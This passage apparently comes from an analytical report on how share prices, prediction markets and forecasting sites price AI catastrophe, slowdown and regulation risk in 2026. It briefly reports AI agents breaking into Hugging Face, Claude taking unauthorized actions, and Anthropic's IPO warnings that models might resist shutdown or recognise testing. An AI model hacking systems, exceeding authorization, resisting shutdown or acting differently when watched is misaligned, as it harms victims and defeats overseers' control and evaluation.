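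Each month, the second test estimates how much the next month's return rises with β across about 3,700 shares. The average of these monthly estimates is called the price of risk. It was positive and statistically significant for misinformation in all 30 versions of the test that Shen tried, while none of the 90 estimates for the other three domains was significant. In the three-month version, the p-values for misinformation stay below 0.05 even after multiplying them by four to allow for the chance that one of four domains would look significant by luck. But the 30 versions reuse the same shares and news, so they are much weaker evidence than 30 independent tests would be.

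The evidence from the first test is weaker. Before adjustment for known influences, the profit was 0.43% a month and not statistically significant. Shen calculated 75 alphas for misinformation using different methods. Only 24 were significant, and 14 of those were significant only at the lenient 10% level.

The gap in sensitivity (β) between the top and bottom groups also fell from 0.092 when Shen sorted the shares to 0.004 during the following month, when the investor held them. Investors should earn compensation for the risk they bear while holding a share, so either most of the measured sensitivity was noise or investors demand a very large return for a very small exposure.

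### Misinformation or policy

The misinformation measure comes from a single topic, whose most common words include "trump", "president", "tiktok" and "election". The matching procedure assigned 36% of that topic to misinformation. Multiplying the topic's series by 0.36 doesn't change which shares respond to it most, so in practice Shen measured the amount of political coverage in articles that mention AI and risk. Of the 20 typical articles reviewed for this topic, 11 described a harm from AI.

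Coverage peaked around governance news, including the EU AI Act, American executive orders, and the Bletchley Declaration, a 2023 statement on AI safety by a group of governments. Shen therefore interprets the measure as clarity about AI policy. The direction of the result partly supports this. If more of this news meant more danger, shares that rose with it would work like insurance, and investors would accept a lower return on them. These shares earned a higher return, which suggests that investors regard the news as good. Investors would want a higher return on companies that gain from clearer rules because those companies would lose value if the rules became less clear.

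This explanation is coherent, but Shen settled on it after seeing the results. Shen had named misinformation in advance as the domain most likely to affect companies in general, but had not predicted the direction of the effect or how it would work. The measure also counts coverage regardless of tone, so an article about a feared ban adds as much as one about a settled rule. The early stages of a law can also leave companies less certain than before.

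Companies that were investing heavily were the most sensitive to this news, which makes sense because firms tend to postpone investment when policy is unclear. But technology companies were no more sensitive than others, which is a strange result for a measure of AI regulation.

The effect was almost as strong in the years before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which shows, as Shen intended, that the later surge in AI coverage didn't create it. This also makes the policy interpretation harder to defend, because the Bletchley Declaration, the 2023 White House order and the passage of the EU AI Act all came after the release. Other political news, such as elections or the dispute over TikTok, may have been responsible. General uncertainty about economic policy is an unlikely explanation, since a standard index of it was barely correlated with Shen's measure. The paper is a single-author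 preprint, and the finding needs replication before anyone treats it as a price for AI governance risk.

### The domain closest to catastrophe

One of the catalogue's domains covers the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems, including severe failures of whole systems. None of the 14 topics matched it, so Shen had no daily series, sensitivities or price of risk for it. The study therefore can't show whether investors demand a large premium for this risk or none. Shen did estimate a price of risk for privacy and security, and it was indistinguishable from zero.

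The newspaper did cover the subject, and one article in the sample had a headline about an AI pioneer's continuing concern over human extinction. But a topic model identifies only broad themes. The theme richest in AI harms, with words such as "human", "model" and "chatgpt", matched malicious use and privacy, so some stories about unsafe systems were probably counted under those labels. Shen had not expected system safety to earn a premium anyway, reasoning that most failures so far have affected particular systems and their users.

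Both tests compare shares with one another, so they could detect only dangers that threaten some companies more than others, such as an accident that leads governments to restrict AI. Even with a good measure of safety news, they would miss extinction risk, because extinction would make every share worthless.

### The July attack and the September call to slow down

Most of the companies at the centre of the 2026 incidents, including OpenAI and Hugging Face, were not publicly traded. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack did have one visible financial consequence, according to Asianet Newsable's *The OpenAI Agent Breach That Led To Nvidia's $13B Hugging Face Deal*. Hugging Face's chief executive cited the attack when asked why the company had explored a sale, and Nvidia agreed to pay about $11.9 billion, plus up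 to $1 billion to keep employees.

Chip share prices put a rough upper limit on how much the listed companies' shares reacted to the July disclosure and to OpenAI's training pause in August. Reuters' *Nasdaq drags on Wall St as AI slowdown fears hammer Nvidia, chipmakers* (2026) reported that an index of chipmakers fell about 6% on September 14 and was heading for its worst day since July 1. So neither earlier event can have caused a one-day fall that large, though either could have caused a smaller one. A training pause is a limited threat to the industry's income. In the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026), analysts said existing models could keep serving customers during a pause. OpenAI had already resumed training by then.

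The September fall followed an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published on Saturday the 12th. He asked AI companies to slow the development of more capable models, though not to stop training them, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed. *뉴욕증시, 반도체주 급락...'AI 개발 속도조절론' 영향* (정, 2026) reports that the chip index closed down 5.86% on Monday. Nvidia lost 3.36% and Intel 5.59%, while the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, lost only 0.48%. If chip shares normally move twice as much as the market, the general decline explains about one percentage point of the chip index's fall, and the other 4.9 points need another explanation.

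Investors had other reasons to sell that day. The Business Times' *US stocks* reported that the 10-year Treasury yield had briefly passed 5% for the first time since 2023, that attacks in the Middle East had raised worries about oil supplies, and that traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates within days.

The timing suggests that Amodei's essay mattered too. Intel and AMD had already lost more than 4% in overnight trading on Sunday, and the Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix fell before New York opened, according to Asianet Newsable's *Chip Stocks Slide After Anthropic Calls For AI Industry Slowdown*. SoftBank, a large shareholder in OpenAI, fell 11%, but OpenAI's chief executive had also just ruled out going public this year.

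The differences between companies are better evidence than the timing. Roytburg (2026) noted in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* that Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta rose by 1.4% to almost 2% that morning. Software companies such as Adobe, which investors had sold for fear of competition from AI, rose by more than 3%. Higher interest rates and oil prices don't explain those gains, but the prospect of a slowdown in AI does, because it would give software firms more time and let the big technology companies spend less on data centres. Chipmakers would lose orders if that happened. The analyst Gil Luria told Roytburg that the big technology companies would stop building and "digest what they have".

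Investors therefore seem to have been pricing governance risk, in the sense of a possible slowdown, because greater fear of an AI catastrophe should have lowered Alphabet's and Adobe's share prices as well. A small increase in that fear could still have gone unnoticed. For example, if a catastrophe would halve the value of every share, and investors raised its probability by 2030 from 0.3% (the expert panel's overall median) to 1% (its figure for rapid progress), share prices would fall by 0.7% × 0.5, or 0.35%, which is an ordinary day's movement.

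Share price moves are also an ambiguous measure of slowdown risk, because they reflect the probability of a slowdown multiplied by the loss it would cause. If investors thought an actual slowdown would halve the value of chipmakers, a fall of 4.9% means they raised its probability by about 10 percentage points. If they expected chipmakers to lose only a quarter of their value, the increase was about 20 points. By contrast, a contract on a pause is meant to measure only the probability.

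Many professionals doubted that a slowdown would happen. Luria pointed out that no company had announced a moratorium on training. In *뉴욕증시, AI 감속론에 반도체주 급락…3대 지수 동반 하락* (김), an investment chief at UBS suggested that the leading laboratories were more interested in shaping rules they could accept, and she expected AI investment to continue. A fund manager in the same article thought the market had wanted lower spending, since it would leave companies with more cash even if profits fell.

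### Elections, chip rules and ordinary bad news

Later falls in AI shares had more direct links to government policy, but their causes are harder to separate.

| Date in 2026 | News that commentators linked to the fall | Nvidia | Other news |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 14 | Amodei's call to slow down | −3.4% | Treasury yield above 5%, expensive oil |
| November 5 | Possible pauses in data-centre construction after the midterm elections | −8.3% by late morning | High borrowing costs |
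| November 16 | New limits on remote access to American chips | −4.1% | Resignation of Nvidia's chief executive |
| Early December | OpenAI behind its revenue targets | −8.3% by late morning | Nvidia's chips found in China, weak jobs report |

The Korea Times' *AI chip stocks drag Wall Street toward worst day* (2026) reported that AMD fell 15.9% on the morning of the November 5 sell-off, and CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, fell 14.9%. Democrats had won nationwide two days earlier, which raised the possibility that governments would halt the construction of some data centres. Borrowing costs had worried investors for months, but the 10-year Treasury yield was lower that day, so a fresh rise in rates can't explain the sell-off.

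The delay weakens the political explanation, though. Nvidia had already fallen 3.2% on Wednesday, the day after the vote, but the American market as a whole had its best day in three months. If investors feared the election result, most of them took a day to act on it. The policy also has little to do with catastrophe. A halt to data-centre construction would reduce chipmakers' orders whatever the motive.

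The new chip rules of November 16 came out during a crisis at Nvidia, which had lost $735 billion in market value since a scandal over its chief executive, according to AP's *Stocks tumble on Wall Street as Nvidia leads another sell-off*. The rules limited remote access to chips, which is CoreWeave's business, so CoreWeave should have suffered most from them. But it fell 6.1%, barely more than AMD's 5.6%, which gives little reason to think the rules themselves moved prices much.

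The December fall is a useful comparison because concern about safety played no obvious part in it. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia plunges 8.3% as AI stocks trigger fresh Wall Street sell-off* attributes it mainly to doubts that AI will earn enough to justify its cost. Nvidia's shares fell more than twice as much as they did after Amodei's call. The Los Angeles Times' *Wall Street shakes again as Nvidia and other jittery AI stocks swing* (2026) describes regulation as the latest in a series of worries, after high share prices and high interest rates. An analyst who saw only the prices could easily mistake a fall caused by disappointing sales for one caused by fear of regulation.

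### Warnings in Anthropic's share offering

Companies that sell shares to the American public must tell investors about the risks. Anthropic's offering document, filed on October 26, devotes 93 of its 335 pages to them, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed its risks in 38 pages. Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misused it or let it act with a high degree of autonomy. The company also warned that its models might resist being shut down and that new ones might arrive too quickly for it to test them properly, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

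Anthropic wrote in an earlier draft that models may recognise when they are being tested, which significantly limits its ability to judge their safety, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*.

Anthropic warned that a serious accident involving any company's advanced AI could bring "sweeping regulatory responses" that would hurt its business. This kind of risk meets Shen's condition for earning a premium, because investors can't avoid it by spreading their money across AI companies. It also explains the pattern of share prices on September 14 more easily than fear of the accident itself does. Anthropic listed narrower political risks too, including special taxes on AI.

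These warnings contain no probabilities. Lawyers have good reason to list every danger they can think of, because shareholders may sue over an omitted risk but rarely over a disclosed one. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic still played down the danger by mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating the control of AI as a routine engineering problem. He also notes that the company won't slow down on its own, though it will admit outside evaluators. So its shareholders would face a slowdown mainly if the whole industry agreed to one or governments imposed it.

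People bought Anthropic's shares despite the warnings. The shares began trading in November and briefly reached their highest price so far in early December. A buyer could accept everything in the document and still pay that price, because she can lose only what she paid for her shares. If Anthropic's technology did trillions of dollars of damage to other people, the harm beyond the company's own value would not reduce what an investor should pay.

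## Prediction markets and platforms on AI catastrophe

Event contracts and forecast questions can address AI disasters more directly than share prices do. Users of Metaculus and Manifold have for years estimated the chances of disasters ranging from a hundred deaths to human extinction. Most of their estimates are higher than the 2026 expert panel's.

### Metaculus on catastrophe and extinction

Two linked questions on Metaculus come closest to the panel's definition of an AI catastrophe. Tamay (2018), in *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%*, asked about a fall of that size within any five-year period, whatever the cause. In November 2025, the combined forecast of 413 users was 35%. A second question, in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series*, asks whether, if a global catastrophe occurred, an AI failure would be the cause. In June 2026, 468 users gave that a 25% chance.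 Multiplying the two figures gives about a 9% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100.

Metaculus users' forecasts imply about a 9% chance of an AI catastrophe, nearly twice the median expert's 5% and almost four times the median superforecaster's 2.4%. Their estimate is higher than the experts' because they think a catastrophe from any cause is far more likely (35%, compared with 10% for the panel's experts). They attribute a smaller share of the danger to AI (25%, compared with the experts' 30% to 67%, depending on the pace of progress). If Metaculus users accepted the experts' 10% and kept their own 25% share, they would put an AI catastrophe at 2.5%, almost the same as the superforecasters.

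The 9% is rough, partly because the forecasters disagree so much. In August 2025, the middle half of the answers ran from 10% to 60% on Tamay's question and from 13% to 54% on Metaculus' question about AI's role. Multiplying the two low figures gives 1.3%, and the two high ones give 32%.

Some of these forecasts also move a lot for no obvious reason. Another question in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* asks whether an AI catastrophe would reduce the population by at least 95%. On December 24, 2024, the forecast was 57%, from 230 users. Six days later it was 45%, from 241 users, and by August 2025 it was 22%. News about AI might justify some of the longer decline, but the 12-point fall over a holiday week probably came from a few people.

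The forecasts for extinction are much lower. The Metaculus question *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024) had a combined forecast of 2% from 76 users by October 2025. This falls between the median forecasts of AI specialists (3%) and superforecasters (0.38%) in the 2022 tournament, which defined extinction in the same way.

That 2% is hard to reconcile with the site's most popular question on the subject, *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017), where about 1,700 users put the chance of extinction from any cause at 1%. Both forecasts can be right only if there are still people alive in 2100 in at least half of the cases where AI reduces humanity to a few thousand. More likely, the 76 people who sought out a question on AI and extinction were more worried than the 1,700 who answered the general one.

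A trader commenting on Manifold's *Will humanity go extinct before 2030?* found a larger inconsistency by multiplying five Metaculus forecasts. At the time, Metaculus users gave a 50% chance of a weak form of general AI by the start of 2027, a 48% chance of superintelligence within three years of that, and a 50% chance that its arrival would go badly. They also gave a 75% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill 95% of humanity, and a 40% chance that a collapse of that size, from any cause, would lead to extinction. Multiplied together, these imply a 3.6% chance of extinction this decade alone, but Metaculus's direct forecast of extinction for the whole century was 1.4%.

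The trader warned against taking the 3.6% seriously, because the events aren't independent and the questions don't quite fit together. But the exercise shows that a reader can get very different answers from Metaculus depending on which questions she picks.

### Smaller disasters

Two other Metaculus questions concern AI malfunctions before 2032. In these questions, a malfunction means that the system behaved unexpectedly and nobody ordered the harm or neglected to supervise the system. In October 2025, Metaculus users gave an 80% chance to a malfunction causing at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and a 40% chance to one causing at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage.

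The panel's experts gave only about a 16% chance of a major AI harm event by 2031, with the threshold set at 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The 80% could be compatible with this, because a serious software failure can do $1 billion of damage without approaching $100 billion. But differing definitions can't explain the 40% for Metaculus's higher threshold. Any malfunction that met that threshold would also count as a major AI harm event, so its probability should be below 16% if the two groups agreed.

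The small number of forecasters might explain this. Only 41 people had answered the question with the higher threshold, Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*. In December 2024, when 36 people had answered, the forecast was 25%. AI developed quickly over the following months, and some of those 36 may have raised their estimates for good reasons. But a few newcomers can also shift the median of such a small group.

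A similar Manifold question, *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, covers incidents that cause $1 billion of damage or kill 100 people. Each death counts as $10 million of damage, so a crash that killed 60 people and destroyed $400 million of property would qualify. The harm has to follow directly from a fairly advanced AI system's decisions or output. A fall in a company's share price after an embarrassing chatbot reply doesn't count.

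In July 2025, traders put the chance of such an incident at 34% by the end of 2026, 53% by 2028, 55% by 2029 and 71% by 2030. Those prices imply that, if no incident had happened before the year began, the chance of one would be 4% in 2029 and 36% in 2030. It's hard to see why the danger would rise ninefold in a year, so the 70 traders probably paid attention to some dates and ignored others.

### Manifold's prices by death toll

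Manifold traders use a play currency called mana (Ṁ), and new users start with Ṁ1,000. The table compares the site's prices for increasingly large AI disasters with the nearest expert medians. The last comparison uses the AI specialists from the 2022 tournament, and the others use the 2026 panel.

| AI disaster | Manifold price | Traders | Date of price | Nearest expert median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
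| 100 deaths or $1 billion, by end of 2030 | 71% | 70 | July 2025 | 16% by 2031, for 50 deaths or $100 billion |
| 1,000 deaths, by end of 2035 | 73% | 6 | February 2026 | 31% by 2035, for 50 deaths or $100 billion |
| 10 million deaths, before 2040 | 18% | 9 | April 2025 | 2% by 2050, for more than 10% of humanity |
| More than 5% of humanity, before 2030 | 5% | 7 | March 2025 | 0.3% by 2030, for more than 10% of humanity |
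| All of humanity, before 2100 | 14% | 814 | June 2026 | 3% by 2100 |

The market's rules explain part of the 73% probability of a thousand deaths. Manifold's *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035?* requires an official report or a major news organisation to name AI as a primary cause. But its creator said that deaths caused by a fleet of self-driving cars could add up over the years, even if the cars were safer than human drivers. Around 40,000 people a year die on American roads. If self-driving cars took over a tenth of the driving and were twice as safe as people, they would still kill about 2,000 a year. A trader could therefore buy "yes" because she expects self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers to become common.

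Even a clear question can have an implausible price. Traders on Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause* bet on when an AI acting unexpectedly will first kill a million people. In February 2026, the prices for dates up to 2100 added up to 78%, leaving 22% for "never". Eight people had traded a total of Ṁ338, about a third of a new user's starting balance.

The prices for that question imply a 15% chance of a million deaths before 2040, while Manifold's *Does an AI disaster kill at least 10,000,000 people before 2040?* stood at 18%, even though ten million deaths can't be likelier than one million. The second question covers more kinds of AI failure, and its price is ten months older, but traders in a serious market would be unlikely to leave the two prices in that order.

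Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who thinks AI will probably kill everyone, commented on Manifold's question *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans*. He wrote that in most cases where AI kills that many people, it kills all of them. If he is right, the question pays out only in the narrower case where AI kills around half a billion people and Manifold still works, so its price omits most of the danger the question appears to cover.

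The 14% for human extinction comes from by far the busiest of these questions. The tracking site Accrue lists 814 traders and a volume of 4.2 million mana, which it shows with a dollar sign. That figure of 14% is seven times Metaculus's 2% for nearly the same event.

Another Manifold user tried to get better information by asking about smaller disasters. *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform* described a series of questions on AI disasters with different death tolls, meant to show how quickly the probability falls as the toll rises. Deaths in wars and plagues roughly follow a power law, in which each tenfold increase in the toll divides the probability by about the same factor.

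Suppose traders put the chance of an AI disaster that kills 1,000 people at 40%, and the chance of one that kills a million at 10%. A thousandfold increase in deaths cuts the probability by a factor of four, so another thousandfold increase, to a billion deaths, should cut it to 2.5%. An analyst could then estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe without a contract that pays out after one.

Scrooge McDuck acknowledges that some people expect a few deaths in self-driving cars and then, within years, everyone dying at once, rather than such a smooth curve. He doesn't think they have enough evidence to depart so far from the usual pattern. The series has also attracted too few traders. At one point the chance of 10,000 deaths was 56% and the chance of 1,000 deaths was 55%, so the curve sloped the wrong way.

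### Why nobody corrects a distant price

Suppose that a contract on human extinction by 2100 trades at 3 cents and a trader is certain that humanity will survive. She can buy "no" for 97 cents and receive $1 in 74 years. Her yearly return is

(1/0.97)^(1/74) − 1 = 0.04%

If money elsewhere earns 4% a year, a guaranteed dollar in 74 years is worth 1.04⁻⁷⁴, or about 5.5 cents, today. A trader who buys "no" at 97 cents would therefore be paying far more than it is worth to her now. Even at Manifold's price of 14%, where "no" costs 86 cents, her return would be only 0.2% a year. An inflated price stays inflated because traders who think it is too high can earn more in a savings account.

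The same calculation shows how wrong a price can be before traders gain by correcting it. At a 4% annual discount rate, a "no" share that is certain to pay in T years is worth 1.04⁻ᵀ today, so buying it makes sense only when "yes" costs more than 1 − 1.04⁻ᵀ. The table assumes that the exchange pays no interest on traders' money.

| Years until payout | Value today of a certain "no" | "Yes" price above which selling it pays |
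|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 cents | 4% |
| 3 | 89 cents | 11% |
| 9 | 70 cents | 30% |
| 24 | 39 cents | 61% |
| 74 | 5.5 cents | 94.5% |

A contract that pays in 2050 could therefore trade at 50% even if every well-informed trader thought the event impossible. A three-year contract could likewise trade at up to 11%, still far above the 0.3% chance the experts gave an AI catastrophe by 2030.

Buyers of "yes" also have to wait for their money, so in theory the delay doesn't favour them. But a "yes" contract on an unlikely event costs only a few cents, which someone might spend just to make a point, while a buyer of "no" has to tie up nearly a dollar. As a result, when the price of an unlikely event stays wrong, it is usually too high.

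A sceptic could hope to sell her "no" shares early, once other traders agree with her. This helps when a contract has a year or two left. If it pays out in 2100, the next buyer faces almost the same wait, so nobody has a strong reason to buy. An exchange could solve most of the problem by paying interest on the money behind open bets.

Play money has the same problem. Mana earns no interest, but users can bet it on questions that settle next month, and Scrooge McDuck says the better returns there make even the "no" side of an extinction question unattractive.

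### The pull in the other direction

The payout problem explained earlier pushes down prices on extinction questions, because no holder of a "yes" share would live to collect. It hardly affects a question about a thousand deaths. For disasters between these extremes, the effect depends on whether the exchange survives, as Yudkowsky's comment suggests.

Sceptics are unwilling to wait for a payout and worried traders would be unable to collect one, so the price mostly reflects people's wish to express a view. A commenter on Kendiukhov's *AI doom markets* called such markets "mana-weighted polls". That seems a fair description of Manifold's 14%, which reflects the views of a self-selected group of users, weighted by how much mana they stake.

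Yudkowsky designed a Manifold question about whether AI will cause human extinction before 2030. To get around the problem that no one could collect winnings after extinction, the site cancels the question in 2027 and returns the stakes, so traders can profit only from price changes before then. Someone who expects fear of AI to grow can buy "yes" hoping to sell it at a higher price. At one point the question stood at 13%, compared with 5% for an ordinary question on nearly the same event.

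The difference of eight percentage points might mean that the payout problem had kept prices from fully reflecting traders' fear. Yudkowsky's readers might also have been more likely to find his question. Even if the design works perfectly, traders have to predict one another's fears, as bond traders do.

### Thin trading and loose rules

Real-money markets can be thinly traded. Accrue's *AI industry downturn by December 31, 2026* describes a contract on the AI business rather than on deaths. In June 2026 the contract's price implied a 22.5% chance of a downturn. Traders had exchanged $2.3 million since it opened, but only about $4,000 in the previous 24 hours. The best offer to buy was 20.3 cents and the best offer to sell was 24.7 cents.

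That 4.4-cent gap is more than twice the median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050. Thin trading also tends to push small probabilities up, because a price near zero has more room to be too high than too low.

Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything?* (2026) notes that, in both theory and practice, markets become more accurate as more people bet. So far, bettors have mostly chosen subjects other than AI catastrophe. For example, Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* mentions a $686,000 market on how many times Elon Musk would tweet in a week.

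Vague rules cause problems even in markets with many traders. A user asked Scrooge McDuck whether a pandemic would count as an AI disaster if a laboratory had used AI to design the virus. He replied that he hadn't decided and it would depend on how far human error, the laboratory's safety record and the AI's contribution explained the deaths. He called it shameful for a market's creator to leave such large ambiguities, especially since he considers engineered plagues a massive risk.

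The creator of Manifold's billion-dollar question has tried to define more precisely which disasters count. A disaster counts if a person tells an AI to cause it and leaves the planning to the AI, but not if the AI serves only as a research assistant. The creator will cancel the question for cases in between. Traders therefore have to forecast both whether a disaster will happen and how the creator will rule on it. That usually pulls prices toward the middle, since neither side can be sure of winning even after the event.

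Metaculus users don't tie up money, so the lock-up problem doesn't affect them, but scores give them as little incentive to forecast 2100 accurately as they give survey participants. Small groups and vague wording affect Metaculus as much as they affect Manifold.

Metaculus forecasts of AI malfunctions are well above the panel's even though no money is locked up there, probably because people who choose to answer questions about AI disasters are more worried than panel members, who are paid to answer every question. For extinction, Metaculus is at 2% and Manifold at 14%, so the lack of any incentive to sell could be inflating Manifold's price considerably. But the two sites also attract different users, and no one has run the same question on both with the same people.

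### Bets paid in advance

A worried person can bet on extinction if she gets paid first. A sceptic gives her $1 now, and she repays a larger sum later if the world survives. If it doesn't, she has already had the use of the money.

Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance of doom within ten years and money earns 4% a year. The fair repayment is

X = 1.04¹⁰/(1 − 0.10) = $1.64

Without the risk, the repayment would be 1.04¹⁰, or $1.48. The extra 16 cents compensates the sceptic for the chance, as she sees it, that nobody will be around to repay him. If he thinks the risk is only 1%, he will accept anything above $1.50, so both expect to gain from any repayment between $1.50 and $1.64.

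An outsider can then infer something about their beliefs from the agreed sum. Rearranging the formula gives p = 1 − 1.04¹⁰/X, so a repayment of $1.60 corresponds to a 7.5% chance of doom. To accept these terms, she must think the risk is at least that high, and he must think it is no higher.

However, the bet is a loan, and a repayment of $1.64 implies interest of 5.1% a year. If the worried person can get a lower rate from a bank, she is better off borrowing there. The sceptic also has to consider whether she will repay him. A 10% chance that she goes bankrupt or refuses to pay raises the fair repayment as much as a 10% chance of doom does, so a high figure could mean that he doubts she will repay.

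For the same reason, exchanges can't easily offer such bets. They normally make traders deposit enough money to cover their losses. If the worried person had to deposit her $1.64 at the start, the bet would be pointless because she would have nothing to spend before the end of the world.

The best-known example is a bet between Yudkowsky and Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, who published the terms on his blog in January 2017. Caplan paid $100 up front. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI that doesn't share human aims ends the world before January 1, 2030. Under their rules, the world has not ended if biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface, so Yudkowsky would still owe the money after an AI catastrophe that killed half of humanity.

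The bet works like a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation, because the repayment doubles in real terms over 13 years. Yudkowsky gains only if the chance of doom is above 1 − (1 + r)¹³/2, where r is the real return he could earn on the money. That threshold is 43% if r is 1%, 27% if r is 3%, and 6% if r is 5%. An outsider who doesn't know which return to use can't infer a useful probability from the bet.

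Caplan gets a return of 5.5% above inflation if he is right and Yudkowsky pays. He might have hoped for about as much from shares, so he didn't need a strong belief about AI to accept the terms either. With $100 at stake, both men probably cared more about putting their disagreement on record than about the money.

### What American law lets exchanges list

An exchange offering a real-money contract on an AI disaster would also be subject to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US agency that regulates prediction markets. According to The Block's *Senate passes 'Death Bets Act' to ban prediction market contracts* (2026), the agency can already block contracts tied to war, terrorism or assassination, but doesn't have to. It can also block contracts on similar activities if it finds them contrary to the public interest. An accident caused by AI doesn't obviously fall into any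 of these categories, though an AI-assisted terrorist attack would.

Exchanges sometimes avoid such contracts even when the CFTC hasn't ordered them to. Earlier in 2026, Polymarket removed a market on whether a nuclear weapon would be detonated, after criticism on social media. Kalshi's chief executive has written that his company doesn't list markets directly tied to death.

On November 19, 2026, the Senate passed the DEATH BETS Act, which would turn much of this into a fixed ban. Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *Senate passes first-ever prediction market bill as Democrats turn up heat* that it was the first bill aimed at prediction markets to pass either chamber of Congress. The bill would bar exchanges and clearinghouses under the CFTC from offering or processing contracts tied to terrorism, assassination, war, US military operations or an individual's death. It would also ban contracts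 whose outcome is reasonably expected to depend mainly on someone's death, even if the wording doesn't mention it.

In late November the bill still needed approval from the House of Representatives before it could go to President Trump. This Week in Gambling's *US Senate Passes DEATH BETS Act* gives the deadline for House approval as January 3, when the congressional session ends. The bill's main new provision is a ban on contracts about individual deaths, since an existing CFTC rule already addresses the other categories. The bill would also stop the commission from dropping the restrictions on its own.

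Whether the ban on contracts involving "an individual's death" would cover an AI disaster contract depends on the contract's terms. A contract on AI killing more than 10% of humanity depends entirely on deaths, but not on any particular person's death. If the phrase means the death of an identifiable person, the ban might not cover a contract on a death toll. If it means anyone's death, the contract would be illegal, and a cautious exchange would probably assume this broader meaning.

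A contract that pays if an AI failure does $100 billion of damage should be allowed, as long as the failure isn't an act of war or terrorism. The expert panel's threshold, 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, is a less clear case. Fifty deaths would usually be the easier condition to meet, so a regulator could argue that the outcome depends mainly on deaths. The simplest solution would be to drop the death condition and pay only on damage.

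But excluding deaths can defeat a contract's purpose. Kalshi ran a market on whether Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, would leave office, which reportedly attracted $54 million in trades. When he was killed, the company refused to pay people who had bet on his departure, because its rules didn't count death as leaving office. An AI damage contract with a similar exclusion could fail to pay in the disasters its buyers feared.

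Supporters of the ban argue that nobody should have a financial reason to want people dead, and that these markets invite insider trading. Federal prosecutors allege that a soldier used secret knowledge of a planned American operation in Venezuela to turn about $33,000 of bets into more than $400,000. He has pleaded not guilty. An AI company employee who knew that a dangerous system had escaped could also bet on what she knew. Her bets would make the price more accurate, but she would profit from keeping quiet while the harm spread.

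Polymarket's chief executive defends markets on conflict as a source of useful information. Banning markets on extinction would lose almost no useful information, because their prices carry so little. More would be lost by banning markets on disasters that kill a few hundred or a few thousand people within the next year or two. Those contracts could pay out and wouldn't lock up money for long, so real-money trading on them might improve on the forecasts of Manifold's handful of players.

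State law is another obstacle for an exchange. Can We Still Govern?'s *The Only Thing Congress Has Banned Is Itself, Kinda* describes a Minnesota law that makes it a crime to operate, host or promote a prediction market. The CFTC challenged the law in court one day after the governor signed it. By July 2026 the agency had taken legal action against nine states, arguing that federal law overrides their gambling rules, and it has since sued others. Most of these disputes concern sports, and the Senate amended the DEATH BETS Act to avoid interfering with them.

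The bill applies only to companies registered with the CFTC, so it wouldn't affect forecasts on Metaculus or play-money questions on Manifold. As reported, the bill also wouldn't stop exchanges from listing contracts on whether governments will restrict AI, because those contracts don't depend on anyone's death.

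## Contracts on AI pauses and regulation

On October 10, 2026, Polymarket posted on X that its traders saw a 40% chance of Anthropic pausing AI training by the end of the month. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) told investors in AI infrastructure that the figure was too high to ignore because the traders had real money at risk.

This price needs much less adjustment to be read as a probability than the price of a contract on a distant catastrophe. The delay hardly matters, because at a 4% annual return, a certain dollar three weeks away is worth 99.8 cents today. A pause might cost owners of chip shares some money, but most people would be about as rich as before. Even if a dollar were worth 5% more than average to traders after a pause, the implied probability would fall only from 40% to 38%.

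Sceptics who think the price is too high also have a reason to push it down. Before fees, a trader who is sure that no pause is coming gains by selling "yes" at any price above about 0.2 cents. For a contract that pays in 74 years, the same calculation gave a threshold of 94.5 cents.

Still, 40% is a high probability for a three-week window. It implies a hazard rate of −ln(0.6)/(21/365), or about 8.9 a year, which means Anthropic would pause training roughly every six weeks. If it paused once every three months, the probability would be about 21%. A trader could defend 40% by pointing to the tense autumn, since Amodei had called for slower development only four weeks earlier. She could also defend it if small pauses counted, but Polymarket's post gave just the percentage and a link, so people who saw only the post couldn't tell whether they did.

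### Which pauses count

AI companies train many models at once, in several stages, and can pause some of this training while the rest continues. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) describes one such pause. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) compares it with OpenAI's two-week pause in August. Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks.

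Whether these events were "pauses" depends on the definition used. Polymarket's rival Kalshi has a very broad contract, *AIPAUSE*, which pays out if xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind pauses development or training "on any model", or any other AI research, for safety reasons.

An older Metaculus question, *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing*, was much stricter. It required one of these companies to announce before 2026 that it was pausing all training runs above a certain size, though the pause could be of any length.

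Manifold's *Will a major tech company publicly pause or limit AI development* requires only a "meaningful limitation", which can include delaying a product. The company must name safety as its main reason and have a market capitalisation above $100 billion or yearly revenue above $50 billion. In May 2026 the price was 25%, and the market had three traders.

The table shows how each definition applies to three events in 2026. The Metaculus question had closed by then, so its column shows how its definition would have applied.

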